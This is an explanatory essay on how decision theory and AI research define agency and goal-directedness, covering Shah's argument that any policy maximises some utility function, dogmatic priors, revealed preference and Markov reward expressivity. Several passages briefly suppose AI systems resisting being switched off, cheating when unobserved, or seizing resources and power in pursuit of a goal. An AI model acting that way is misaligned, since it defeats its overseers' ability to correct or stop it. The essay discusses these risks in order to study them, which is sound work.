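# Definitions of agency, and whether defining agents as optimisers counts too many things as goal-directed

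## What a definition of agency has to do

In ordinary speech, an agent is something that acts, usually to bring about a result. People and most animals are agents, and companies and some computer programs may be too. Decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence use a more exact definition, in which an agent is a system that optimises an objective. A function scores outcomes, and the agent acts to make the score high. This definition works well when we already know which parts of a situation are agents and only want to know what they will do. It quickly runs into problems as a test for whether something is an agent. A rock on a riverbed stays where it is, and if staying put counts as an objective, the definition seems to count the rock as an agent.

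Almost nobody thinks a rock is an agent, but it is hard to write a definition that excludes rocks and includes people, and there have been many attempts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists seven characterisations of agents, from cybernetics to the philosophy of mind, and adds an eighth. Much of this literature uses the term *goal-directedness* rather than agency, meaning the property of acting in order to bring something about. Authors define that property differently, and some would call a system an agent even if it lacked goal-directedness.

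### The vocabulary of decisions

A small example from Kenton and colleagues introduces most of the terms. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise.

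A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, here 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. *Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9) or by slipping when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1), so the expected utility of going right is 0.70. The expected utility of going left is 0.30. A mouse that maximises expected utility therefore goes right, though it still fails to get the cheese three times in ten.

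"Outcome" can mean either a state of the world, such as the mouse having the cheese, or a whole *history*, the sequence of observations and actions up to a given moment. The distinction matters a good deal. A utility function over histories, unlike one over final states, can distinguish between two mice that end up with the same cheese by different routes.

A system's *policy* specifies its action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history. If a mouse makes only one move, its policy can be as short as "go right" or "go right with probability 0.6". If the mouse then looks around and makes a second move, the policy must also cover everything it might see, including things it never will. A policy therefore contains much more than a record of behaviour, which covers only the history that occurred.

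When a problem has many steps, it is often convenient to use a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step. The utility is the sum of those numbers, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a piece of cheese worth 1 now is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later.

The usual mathematical setting for such problems is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. Suppose the row has ten squares instead of three and the mouse can see the cheese. The states are the squares the mouse might occupy, the actions are left and right, the ice determines the probabilities, and the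 cheese provides the reward. If the mouse cannot see the cheese, part of the state is hidden, and the mouse has to rely on its past observations and actions.

### The standard definition

Kenton and colleagues put the definition common to decision theory, game theory, economics and AI in a line: an agent selects a policy to optimise an objective. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave a version with all the parts on show. They describe an agent by a function f from sequences of percepts to actions, which is a policy without the randomness. Put f in an environment E, and the two together produce a sequence of states, effects(f, E). A utility function U scores that sequence, so the value of the policy in that environment is

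V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E)).

A designer who does not know which environment the agent will face takes the average over the possible ones, weighted by their probabilities p(E):

V(f) = Σ p(E) · V(f, E).

A perfectly rational agent has a function f that maximises V(f) over all possible functions. The mouse on the ice fits this scheme, with four possible environments, one for each combination of cheese on the right or left and a slip or no slip. "Go right" succeeds in two of them, with probabilities 0.675 and 0.025, which add up to the earlier 0.70.

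Hardly anything meets this standard if it is read strictly. Choosing takes computation and computation takes time, so perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. Russell and Subramanian claim that no possible program could play tournament chess with perfect rationality, because finding the best move takes longer than the clock allows. They propose replacing this standard with the best program that a given machine can run. Others read "optimises" as "does well by", which includes people and chess programs but doesn't settle how well an agent must do.

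The utility function in this scheme is also external to the agent. For Russell and Subramanian, it defines the designer's problem. Some designs may contain a representation of it, but, they write, "this is by no means required". If the objective need not be anywhere in the system, an observer can supply one, which is how the rock comes to count as an optimiser. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives a simple construction on which any policy maximises some utility function.

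These problems matter little for textbooks, which use "agent" even more broadly and make optimising part of the definition of a *rational* agent. In the course notes of Tinelli and Russell (2018), *Intelligent Agents*, anything with sensors to take in its surroundings and effectors to change them is an agent, while a rational agent is one that tries to score as high as it can on some performance measure. Roli's slides *Intelligent agents*, which follow the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, list thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. Designers can accept such a broad definition because they know what the thing they are designing is for. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, goes further and assumes that all goals can be expressed as maximising an expected sum of rewards. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes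 this assumption, the *reward hypothesis*, as central to current theory.

People want a narrower definition of agency when they meet a system whose purposes they don't already know, because they want to predict it, explain it, or judge whether an AI system may pursue ends of its own. The most important predictions are about new situations. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Even if nobody has yet tried to switch it off, anyone who believes its goal is to get the coffee has reason to expect it to resist, since it can't fetch anything while it is off. If the robot doesn't really have that goal, they will expect resistance that never comes. The stakes are higher with more competent systems. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) points out that AI systems which pursue goals very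 competently will probably be better than people at achieving them, which is a serious risk if those goals differ from ours.

### Eight test cases

A small set of examples recurs in the literature. The wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* lists twenty-one, including evolution, a plant and a rocket's targeting system, but eight are enough here.

- A rock. It does nothing at all, and yet doing nothing can be exactly right for some result. Kenton and colleagues imagine a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, so that no other rock could reduce the flow of water any further.
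- A ball rolling into a valley. Wherever in the valley it starts, it ends up at the bottom, and a knock on the way down makes no difference. Persistence of this kind is just what makes people suspect a goal in other things. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, compares the ball alone with a ball that has a robot to look after it. A barrier stops the lone ball, whereas a good enough robot lifts the ball over. Flint finds a whole series of systems between the two, with no obvious place to draw a line.
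- A thermostat. It senses the temperature, acts on the heater and has a setting that looks a lot like a goal. It is also little more than a switch.
- A robot twitching at random. Connect a random number generator to a robot's motors and the result moves, unlike the rock, and has a perfectly good policy, since every action has a probability. Nothing about the movements suggests that they are for anything.
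- A lookup table that copies an expert. Shah imagines two players of noughts and crosses. One works out its moves by minimax, a procedure that looks ahead on the assumption that the opponent will always make the best reply. The other finds the same moves in an enormous table. They play identically. But reverse the rules, so that three in a row loses, and the minimax player still plays perfectly while the table goes on making threes.
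- A bottle cap that keeps water in. The example is from Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, who credits it to Abram Demski. The cap makes a large difference to a result that somebody wants, and somebody made it for that purpose, but it is a rigid piece of plastic.
- A chess program. It searches through possible moves and plays the one that scores best, so it is about as clear a case of optimisation inside a machine as anyone could ask for. All of it takes place inside the game, though. An ordinary chess program in a winning position does nothing to stop its owner from pulling the plug, and it is not obvious whether "it wants to win" is then the right description.
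- A mouse seeking cheese. This is the easy one, in that most people would call the mouse an agent without a second thought. The difficulty is in stating its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it would still go for cheese that it could only eat later, and whether the goal is really to stave off hunger.

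### Counting too much and counting too little

A definition of agency can mistakenly include things that are not agents, which is called *overattribution*, or exclude things that are. One simple definition makes both mistakes. Under this definition, a system optimises an objective to the extent that the objective reaches a much higher value than it would if the system did not exist or acted randomly.

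Filan's bottle cap meets this condition, since without it the water would evaporate or spill. A defender might reply that the cap should not count, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than "an optimiser" does. Filan's second example, his own liver, has no simple description. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would raise his bank balance much further. The definition therefore counts the liver as optimising his bank balance. Filan thinks this is plainly wrong, and it is difficult to disagree.

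Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes the opposite failure. The title refers to a kind of example from the philosophy of moral responsibility, in which someone does a thing by choice while a hidden device is ready to force them to do it. In Filan's version, a fairly good Go player is thinking hard about how to win. Unnoticed behind the player stands Shin Jinseo, a master and the stronger player, who will take over if the player blunders or dies. Removing the player would raise that side's chances of winning, so the player fails the test for optimising towards a win, despite choosing moves in order to win. One reader objected that a player who cared only about the side's winning ought to let Shin play, so carrying on is a failure to optimise for that goal. The objection would be fair if the player knew about Shin. As the same reader grants, the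 difficulty is how to allow for an agent that is mistaken about its situation.

An agent may also be unable to reach its goal, whatever it believes. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so every policy is optimal, and a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that searches every corner. Both mice count as pursuing cheese if the definition requires only optimal behaviour, and neither does if it requires success. A definition of agency therefore has to distinguish being directed towards a goal from being able to attain it.

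Some accounts of agency give a degree instead of a yes or no. This makes borderline cases less of a problem, but a scale can still wrongly rank a bottle cap above a mouse.

### Behaviour and structure

Definitions also differ in the evidence they allow. A *behavioural* definition is based only on what a system does, or would do in various circumstances. A *structural* definition, which Rajcic and Søgaard call mechanistic, is based on how the system works inside. The best-known source of behavioural definitions is Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system by ascribing beliefs, desires and rationality to it.

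Behavioural and structural definitions can classify the same system differently. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* illustrates this with an analogy from computer science. A non-deterministic automaton is an idealised machine that may have several possible next steps at once, while a deterministic one always has exactly one. A deterministic machine can emulate a non-deterministic one, which makes it non-deterministic by its behaviour but deterministic by its mechanism. The two players of noughts and crosses are a similar case. As long as the rules stay the same, a behavioural definition must classify both players the same way, but a structural definition need not. A behavioural definition can also distinguish them if it includes how they would play under reversed rules. It therefore matters a great deal whether a behavioural definition covers only what the system has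 done, its whole policy, or also what it would do in a different environment.

Filan wants a structural definition of optimisation, one that can be checked without running the program, because part of the point of defining optimisation is to avoid unknowingly running programs that do it. Filan also rejects defining an optimiser as something whose behaviour can be predicted from an objective but not usefully from its mechanics. Anyone with the source code can compute the behaviour mechanically, so under that definition a program would stop being an optimiser once someone had read its code.

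Defining agency by a system's internal structure also has difficulties. Shah observes that many humans are goal-directed although they have no goal "baked into the brain" that they use to choose actions, so a definition that requires one may exclude the clearest examples of agents. Searching for the best action is not enough to make a system goal-directed, since a program could search through its possible actions and pick one whose name begins with the letter A. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* argues that people ultimately care about a range of possible behaviours, some of them dangerous, and that even a purely structural definition is of interest because of the behaviour it implies. In a later review of his bottle-cap post, Filan still held that agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system", but knew of no definition that would let anyone identify agency from those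 workings.

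## Why any decision procedure can be said to maximise something

If any function can count as an objective, defining an agent as a system that optimises an objective excludes nothing, because every policy is optimal for some function. Once we know the policy, we can write such a function in one line. Finding an objective after the fact in this way is called *rationalisation*.

### Rewarding a system for what it does anyway

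Shah's construction starts from a complete policy, so we know what the system would do after every history h. Then let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Shah calls U a utility function, but it is a reward function, since the system receives it at every step. It is an odd one because it depends on the whole history and the action, but not on anything the action might bring about, such as cheese or coffee.

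Suppose a robot twitches left or right, a lamp then shows red or green, and the robot twitches left or right again. Its policy needs five entries: one for the first twitch, and one for each combination of first twitch and colour. We choose each entry by tossing a coin, so the policy is not designed for any purpose. The coin gives left for the first twitch, then right if the lamp shows red and left if it shows green. If the first twitch had been to the right, the second would also be to the right, whichever colour the lamp showed.

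| What the robot does | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy throughout | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Departs from it at the first step only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Departs from it at the second step only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Departs from it at both steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that departs from the coin-tossed policy only when the lamp shows red scores 2 − p on average, where p is the probability of red. A robot that follows the policy scores 2 whatever p is, so we don't need to know anything about the lamp. If both colours are possible, four of the robot's 32 available policies score 2. Those four differ only in what they would do after a first twitch to the right, which none of them makes, so the coin-tossed policy is in effect the only optimal one.

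Longer policies work the same way. Over a fixed number of steps, each step that follows the policy earns 1 and each departure earns 0. If the steps go on for ever, even a robot that departs from its policy once earns an infinite total, so the rewards need discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that always follows its policy earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and one that departs only at the third step earns 9.19. A rock also earns the maximum, because its policy is to stay put after every history and it always does.

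### Episodes that can end

These totals assume that the number of steps doesn't depend on what the robot does. If the robot can also choose *stop*, which ends the episode, the construction can fail.

If an episode lasts at most three steps, a policy that stops at step one can fail to be optimal for the function that was meant to make it optimal. The policy still specifies actions for histories it never produces, and it might specify "twitch left" after any history that begins with a twitch. A robot that follows the policy earns 1, and the episode ends. A robot that twitches left at step one earns nothing for that step, but it then follows the policy at steps two and three, earning 1 each time for a total of 2.

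The corrected version gives a reward of 1 at a step only if every action so far, including the latest, matches the policy. The robot that stops at once still gets 1, but the one that twitches first now gets 0. This works in general because a robot that has followed the policy so far gets 1 now and possibly more later if it continues, but gets 0 from then on if it departs. Shah, who had assumed that episodes never end, accepted the correction. Either version works under that assumption.

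The correction came from a co-author of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), the paper that Shah credits for the construction. Leike and colleagues propose training AI systems on a reward function learned from a user's feedback. To show that a suitable reward function exists, they define H as the set of histories in which the system behaves as intended, without failures such as resisting the off switch or cheating when nobody is watching. The system receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history is in H. They argue that if H isn't empty, every optimal policy stays in H with probability 1. They call the example trivial and say the hard part is learning such a reward from a reasonable amount of data.

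Shah draws a less hopeful conclusion from the idea. Replacing H with the histories that agree with a given policy makes that policy optimal, however pointless it is. A history that leaves this set can't get back in, so the repair is already built in. A reward function can capture any behaviour a user might want, and for the same reason, maximising a reward function rules out no behaviour.

An older version of the idea appears in *Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011), which discusses agents that maximise a utility function over their whole history of interaction with the world. Dewey called them O-maximisers. No behaviour is characteristic of them, because "any agents can be written in O-maximizer form". Any agent A maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is the one A would have taken, and 0 otherwise. This function scores the history once, as a whole,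 so its length doesn't matter.

One critic objected that the resulting machine works out what A would do, labels that action with a 1 and then does it, so the labelling makes no difference to what the machine does. A defender replied that without the labelling it wouldn't be a maximiser. The critic seems right about the machine, but the construction shows only that A's behaviour can be described as maximising something, and it is a poor guide to how anything works inside.

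### Policies that act at random

So far every policy has been deterministic, but the randomly twitching robot has only probabilities. Write π(a | h) for the probability that it takes action a after history h, and Q(h, a) for the most it can expect to earn if it does. After h, its policy can expect at most

Σ π(a | h) · Q(h, a),

which is a weighted average of the Q values. An average equals the largest of its numbers only if every number with any weight is equally large. A policy that mixes actions is therefore optimal only if it is *indifferent* among them, meaning that they all have the same expected value.

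For example, the mouse on the ice could expect a utility of 0.70 from going right and 0.30 from going left. If it goes right with probability 0.6, it can expect 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.54, which is worse than always going right. We can make this mixture optimal by choosing a utility function on which left and right are equally good, but then always going left and every other mixture are optimal too.

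No utility function singles out the probability 0.6, because a utility function scores histories, and a history records that the mouse went right but not how likely it was to do so. A function that scores the probabilities themselves could peak at 0.6, but maximising it would not be maximising expected utility.

A weaker version of the indicator construction works for random policies. The function assigns 1 to every action the policy might take and 0 to all others. The policy maximises this function, but so does every other policy that takes only those actions. If a robot twitches according to a random number generator that can produce any movement, every action gets 1 and the function is constant. The robot therefore maximises something, but only in the sense that any behaviour, including standing still, maximises a constant function.

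The robot's twitching can also be rationalised after the fact, with a utility function that rewards exactly what it did. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that an agent could always have a utility function that rates its actual history above any other. Shah applies this to a robot that breaks down mid-twitch, saying it must have been maximising a function that gave 1 to its breaking at that moment. Such a function singles out one history, but it doesn't rationalise the robot's policy, because the robot twitches differently on the next run and needs another function.

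### Rigging the beliefs

We can also make a choice count as optimal by changing the probabilities instead of the utilities. Suppose the mouse goes left. That is a mistake if the cheese has a 0.9 chance of being on the right. But if the mouse believes the chance is 0.1, it should go left, even with the value of the cheese still set at 1. Justifying a whole policy this way requires a stronger belief, such as that any departure from the policy ends in disaster.

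*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) made this precise for AIXI, Hutter's idealised learning agent. AIXI starts with a *universal prior*, which gives some weight to every environment that a program could simulate. It updates the weights as it receives observations and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Many universal priors are possible because the weights can vary.

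Given one of these priors and any policy π that a program can compute, we can define an environment ν that behaves as the prior predicts for as long as the agent does what π would do. The first time the agent departs from π, it goes to what Leike and Hutter call hell, where the reward is 0 forever. We then build a new prior with weight ½ on ν and weight ε/2 on the original prior, where ε is a small positive number. (The weights need not add up to 1, since only their ratio matters here.) Leike and Hutter call the result a *dogmatic prior*.

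An agent with this prior that has followed π so far has learned nothing about the threat, because both parts of its prior predict the same observations along that path. It still gives weight 1/(1 + ε) to ν and ε/(1 + ε) to the original prior. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, departing from π is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is worth whatever the original prior predicts. If that is more than ε, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one.

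With ε = 0.1, the agent assigns a probability of about 0.91 to the threat and can expect at most about 0.09 of the maximum reward from deviating from π. It follows π as long as its expected reward from π is more than a tenth of the maximum. If it expects less than that, it has little to lose by deviating and may do so. For an agent with a finite lifetime, ε can be made small enough to rule out this exception in every history the agent could encounter. For every policy, there is then a universal prior under which it is the only optimal policy.

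Like the constant function, a prior can make every policy optimal. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that does this for agents with a finite lifetime. In effect, the agent believes that a hidden string of random bits scrambles its actions before they reach the world, so that nothing it does affects what it will see. Under this prior, a rock and a robot moving at random would both be behaving optimally.

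They also draw a consequence for Shane Legg and Hutter's well-known measure of machine intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. With a suitable choice of prior, any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

This second route matters because it works even if we allow only sensible objectives. That restriction would exclude the indicator function, but the dogmatic agent's objective is sensible. Only its beliefs are strange, and experience won't correct them, since an agent that never departs from π never finds out what would have happened if it had. Leike and Hutter think such priors should count as unnatural, and both constructions are suspicious for the same reason, which is that someone has to know the policy first and then copy it into the utilities or the beliefs.

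### Options described too finely to be inconsistent

Economists and philosophers knew a form of this problem from revealed-preference theory, which infers what people prefer from what they choose. On a strict reading, preferring A to B simply means choosing A when both are available. The theory gets its content from consistency conditions such as transitivity, under which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A.

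Amartya Sen gave an awkward case in which a guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when offered the two apples. These choices form a cycle, yet the guest is not being unreasonable. The natural response is to say that taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one is a different option from taking the big apple and leaving the orange, which removes the cycle.

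How far can such redescription go? John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) concerns the view, named after David Hume, that no preference is irrational on its own. An extreme Humean stops there. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations are irrational, intransitive ones among them. Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is a mountain, and not when it is Rome. So there are really four options, and Maurice ranks them in a perfectly good order:

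home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

Anyone with circular preferences can do the same, whether or not they can justify it. If every option counts as a new one whenever the alternatives change, nobody's choices are ever intransitive, so requiring transitivity rules nothing out. Broome sees two ways to prevent this. One is to count options as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between options when the difference doesn't make it rational to prefer one. Both put rational constraints on individual preferences, which a Humean cannot accept, so Broome concludes that the moderate position collapses into the extreme one.

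James Dreier defends the moderate position in *Rational preference* (1996), but agrees that choices alone can never show that someone's preferences are intransitive. Suppose someone chooses X over Y, later Y over Z, and later still Z over X. The Y rejected in the first choice is not quite the Y chosen in the second, since it was offered at a different time and with a different alternative. Dreier therefore proposes asking the person about their preferences. Maurice's preferences are in order if he cares what staying at home is an alternative *to*, but irrational if he simply hadn't noticed the circle. The test can also take the form of a preference between mountaineering and "staying at home instead of going to Rome", though nobody could ever offer those two as a pair. A purely behavioural definition of agency excludes this kind of evidence.

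Dreier also thinks it misleading to treat "maximise expected utility" as advice. Someone whose preferences break the axioms of decision theory has no utility function to maximise, and someone whose preferences obey them is maximising one already. Shah read Dreier after writing the 2018 post and found nearly all of the post's technical content in Dreier. The two constructions are closely related. A utility function over whole histories treats every history as a separate outcome, which is about as finely as anyone can divide outcomes, so no two choices are ever between the same options. Later philosophers have held that a successful account must avoid this. *What We Choose, What We Prefer*, for instance, aims to define options so that people can actually violate the axioms.

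### Rewards recovered from behaviour

The same emptiness was a practical obstacle in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000 that the problem has degenerate solutions. A reward of zero in every state makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. This holds even when rewards depend only on the state, where the indicator construction isn't generally available.

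The data can't rule out such solutions because of how optimality is defined. A policy is optimal for a reward function if, in every state, changing one action and then returning to the policy would do no better. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the rewards. Zero rewards always satisfy them, and if two reward functions satisfy them, so does their sum. Ng and Russell therefore needed further criteria, and preferred reward functions with small rewards under which departing from the observed policy would lose a lot of reward. These criteria are reasonable, but the researcher supplies them rather than inferring them from the behaviour.

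Leike and colleagues define a "reward-result gap" as the difference between the reward function a system was given and the one it seems to be optimising, meaning the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its policy. But more than one reward function can fit the same policy, so the gap has no definite size without a rule for choosing one.

### The argument against optimisation-based definitions

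Coherence arguments purport to show that anyone whose choices don't maximise expected utility is open to avoidable losses. Some people had concluded that a sufficiently intelligent AI system must therefore pursue goals, and Shah objected to this reasoning. Ronny Fernandez, replying to Shah, set out the objection in steps, roughly as follows.

1. Every policy maximises some utility function.
2. Not every policy is goal-directed.
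3. So maximising some utility function is not enough to make a system goal-directed.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the constructions above establish the first premise, although every other policy may also maximise the utility function that a random policy maximises. That premise depends on letting the utility function range over histories and actions. If the function can depend only on states of the world, some policies maximise only a constant function.

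The second premise rests on examples. A robot that merely twitches is very different from one whose goal is to twitch as much as possible. The second robot would protect its motors and secure a supply of power, and if it were clever enough it could be dangerous. The first would do none of this, and even if it broke down, it would still have done exactly what its indicator function rewards. Shah admits to relying on intuition here, without a formal definition of goal-directedness. One could consistently reject the premise and hold that everything is goal-directed in some weak sense, but the term would then no longer distinguish the mouse from the rock. Anyone who wanted to predict their behaviour would need another term for that difference.

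A more interesting objection is that the twitching robot is stupid, while the debate was about intelligent systems. Shah answers that the robot could have an excellent model of the world and know how to bring about all sorts of results, yet still twitch because the model had no influence on its motors. Anyone who refuses to call this intelligence has made having goals part of what the word means. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from anything about maximising utility.

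The conclusion is only that every decision procedure maximises some function. The claim that a mouse maximises its chance of getting the cheese specifies the function, so it can be false. A definition may also restrict which functions count, for example to simple ones, or to those the system itself stores and uses. Shah expects a system that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down. Fernandez accepts the argument as sound but thinks it doesn't address what matters, which is whether treating the system as a maximiser is the best way to predict it.

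The argument also leaves open whether maximising is necessary for having goals in any informative sense. If every policy maximises something, then every goal-directed policy does, but so does the behaviour of a rock. The condition is informative only if some systems can fail it, which again means restricting the functions. Some critics of Shah think the coherence arguments only ever claimed that if a system has goals, expected utility is the right way to model how it pursues them. Shah does not dispute this and objects only to inferring that a system has goals from the fact that it maximises expected utility. If all we know about the coffee robot is that it maximises some utility function, we can't tell whether it will resist being switched off, because there is a utility function that fits either behaviour.

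## When calling a system a maximiser says something

If an objective can depend only on the present state, the indicator function is ruled out, and some policies maximise nothing except a constant function. Calling a system a maximiser is then a claim that could be false.

### Three squares in a ring

Suppose a mouse lives on three squares, A, B and C, arranged in a ring. At each step it can stay where it is or move to the next square, from A to B, B to C, or C to A. Each square gives the mouse a fixed reward for every step it spends there, and the discount factor is 0.9. For which rewards is it optimal to keep going round the ring for ever?

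Let A be the best square, or one of the best. A mouse that stays at A earns a discounted total of 10 × r(A). One that starts at A and circles earns

10 × [0.369 r(A) + 0.332 r(B) + 0.299 r(C)].

The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of the three rewards, so it equals r(A) only if B and C are as good as A. Circling is therefore optimal only if all three rewards are equal, and then everything else the mouse could do is optimal too. For example, if A and B are worth 1 and C is worth 0.9, staying earns 10 and circling earns 9.70. Other discount factors between 0 and 1 change the weights but not the conclusion.

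Circling is optimal under a simple reward on actions. If every move earns 1 and every stay earns 0, a mouse that circles gets the maximum of 10, and each stay would lower its total by 1.

The rock and the randomly twitching robot also fail the state-only test. The rock stays wherever it is. Staying is optimal at A only if B is no better than A, at B only if C is no better than B, and at C only if A is no better than C, so all three rewards must be equal. The robot sometimes stays and sometimes moves, whichever square it is on. Mixing two actions is optimal only if each action is optimal, so circling would also have to be optimal, which again requires equal rewards.

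Eight policies assign one fixed action to each square. Apart from always staying and always moving, each is the only optimal policy for some state-only reward. Staying at A and moving from B and C is optimal for a reward of 1 at A and 0 elsewhere. Staying at A and B and moving from C is optimal for rewards of 1 at A, 0.95 at B and 0 at C, because the mouse can reach A from B only through C, and that detour would earn 9.05, against 9.5 for staying. The restriction therefore excludes only two policies here, but it does exclude the rock and the robot, which is encouraging.

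The result depends on two generous assumptions. We have to know what the rock would do on all three squares, because a rock we only see at A looks the same as a mouse that loves A. We also have to pretend that the rock could move. If staying is its only option, staying is optimal for every reward, and the test again rules nothing out.

The states must also be fairly coarse. We could split each state in two by recording whether the mouse has just moved, just as Maurice counts one option as two. There would then be six states instead of three, and a reward of 1 for having just moved would depend only on the state. Circling would be uniquely optimal under that reward.

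A definition of agency that allowed only state-based functions would exclude many human goals as well as the rock. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who examined this dispute in 2019, gives the example of someone who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether the writer succeeded, because the records of earlier years may be lost or false. Shah suggested to him the example of someone who wants to play a great song all the way through, and who would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises, or about acting honestly while pursuing a goal, also have preferences of this kind.

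State-only utility functions make some general predictions possible. The AI researcher Alex Turner proved that if rewards are drawn at random, independently for each state, then as the discount factor approaches 1, optimal policies tend to lead to parts of the environment from which the agent can reach more final states. Some rewards make twitching or doing nothing optimal, but they are rare. Suppose instead that we assign utilities at random to whole histories, and that every action leaves equally many histories open. Then each action is equally likely to lead to the best history, so knowing that a system is a maximiser doesn't help us predict where it will go.

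### Rewards attached to single steps

Reinforcement learning usually uses a *Markov reward*, which falls between a state-only reward and one that depends on the whole history. It can depend on the present state and action, and perhaps on the next state, but not on anything earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* which tasks a designer can express with such a reward.

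A designer can easily favour a single policy with one fixed action for each state by rewarding exactly those actions. The exception is states that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a case from Abel and colleagues in which two policies differ only in such a state. Both policies always earn the same reward, so no reward function can make one better than the other.

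Abel and colleagues considered three kinds of task in which the designer wants something other than one best policy: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they proved that no Markov reward can express what the designer wants for some tasks in some environments.

The following task has the same "exactly one of the two" structure as one of the paper's examples. A robot visits the kitchen and then the hall, and in each room it either whistles or keeps quiet. Its task is to whistle in exactly one of the rooms. Let k₁ and k₀ be the values of whistling and keeping quiet in the kitchen, and h₁ and h₀ the same values in the hall, with any discounting already included. The two acceptable policies have values k₁ + h₀ and k₀ + h₁, and the two unacceptable ones have values k₁ + h₁ and k₀ + h₀. Both pairs add up to k₁ + k₀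 + h₁ + h₀, so the acceptable policies cannot each have a higher value than both unacceptable ones.

A reward that could depend on what the robot did in the previous room would solve the problem, because it could be higher when the robot does the opposite. Abel and colleagues give "always move the same direction" on a grid as another task that no Markov reward captures if the state records only the agent's position, because whether a step north is right depends on the direction of the earlier steps.

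They also checked how common such failures are. In small environments, most with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each condition and ran an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Under nearly every condition, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The limit comes partly from using a single number as the reward at each step. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards at once can always characterise a set of deterministic policies.

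These results matter less for a definition of agency than they may seem to, because they concern what a designer can ask for, while a definition has to deal with one system and its one policy. But Markov rewards do rule out some single policies, those that depend on the past. For example, a mouse on the ring might wait two steps on each square before moving on. On any given square it sometimes stays and sometimes moves, so a Markov reward that made its policy optimal would have to make staying and moving equally good everywhere, and its pattern would then be no better than any other.

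### Choices as a list of numbers

The best-known result connecting choices with utilities is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns *lotteries*, such as a 50% chance of outcome A, a 20% chance of B and a 30% chance of C. It has four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
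- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, mixing both with the same chance of some third lottery doesn't change that.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function over outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

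Shah recommends thinking of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. N outcomes form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a complete record of which outcome an agent would choose from each pair has 4,950 entries if N is 100. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the 100 outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the agent's choices among them satisfy the axioms, 100 numbers are enough to describe those choices too. The theorem allows any numbers, so it doesn't require an agent to value money, survival or anything else in particular.

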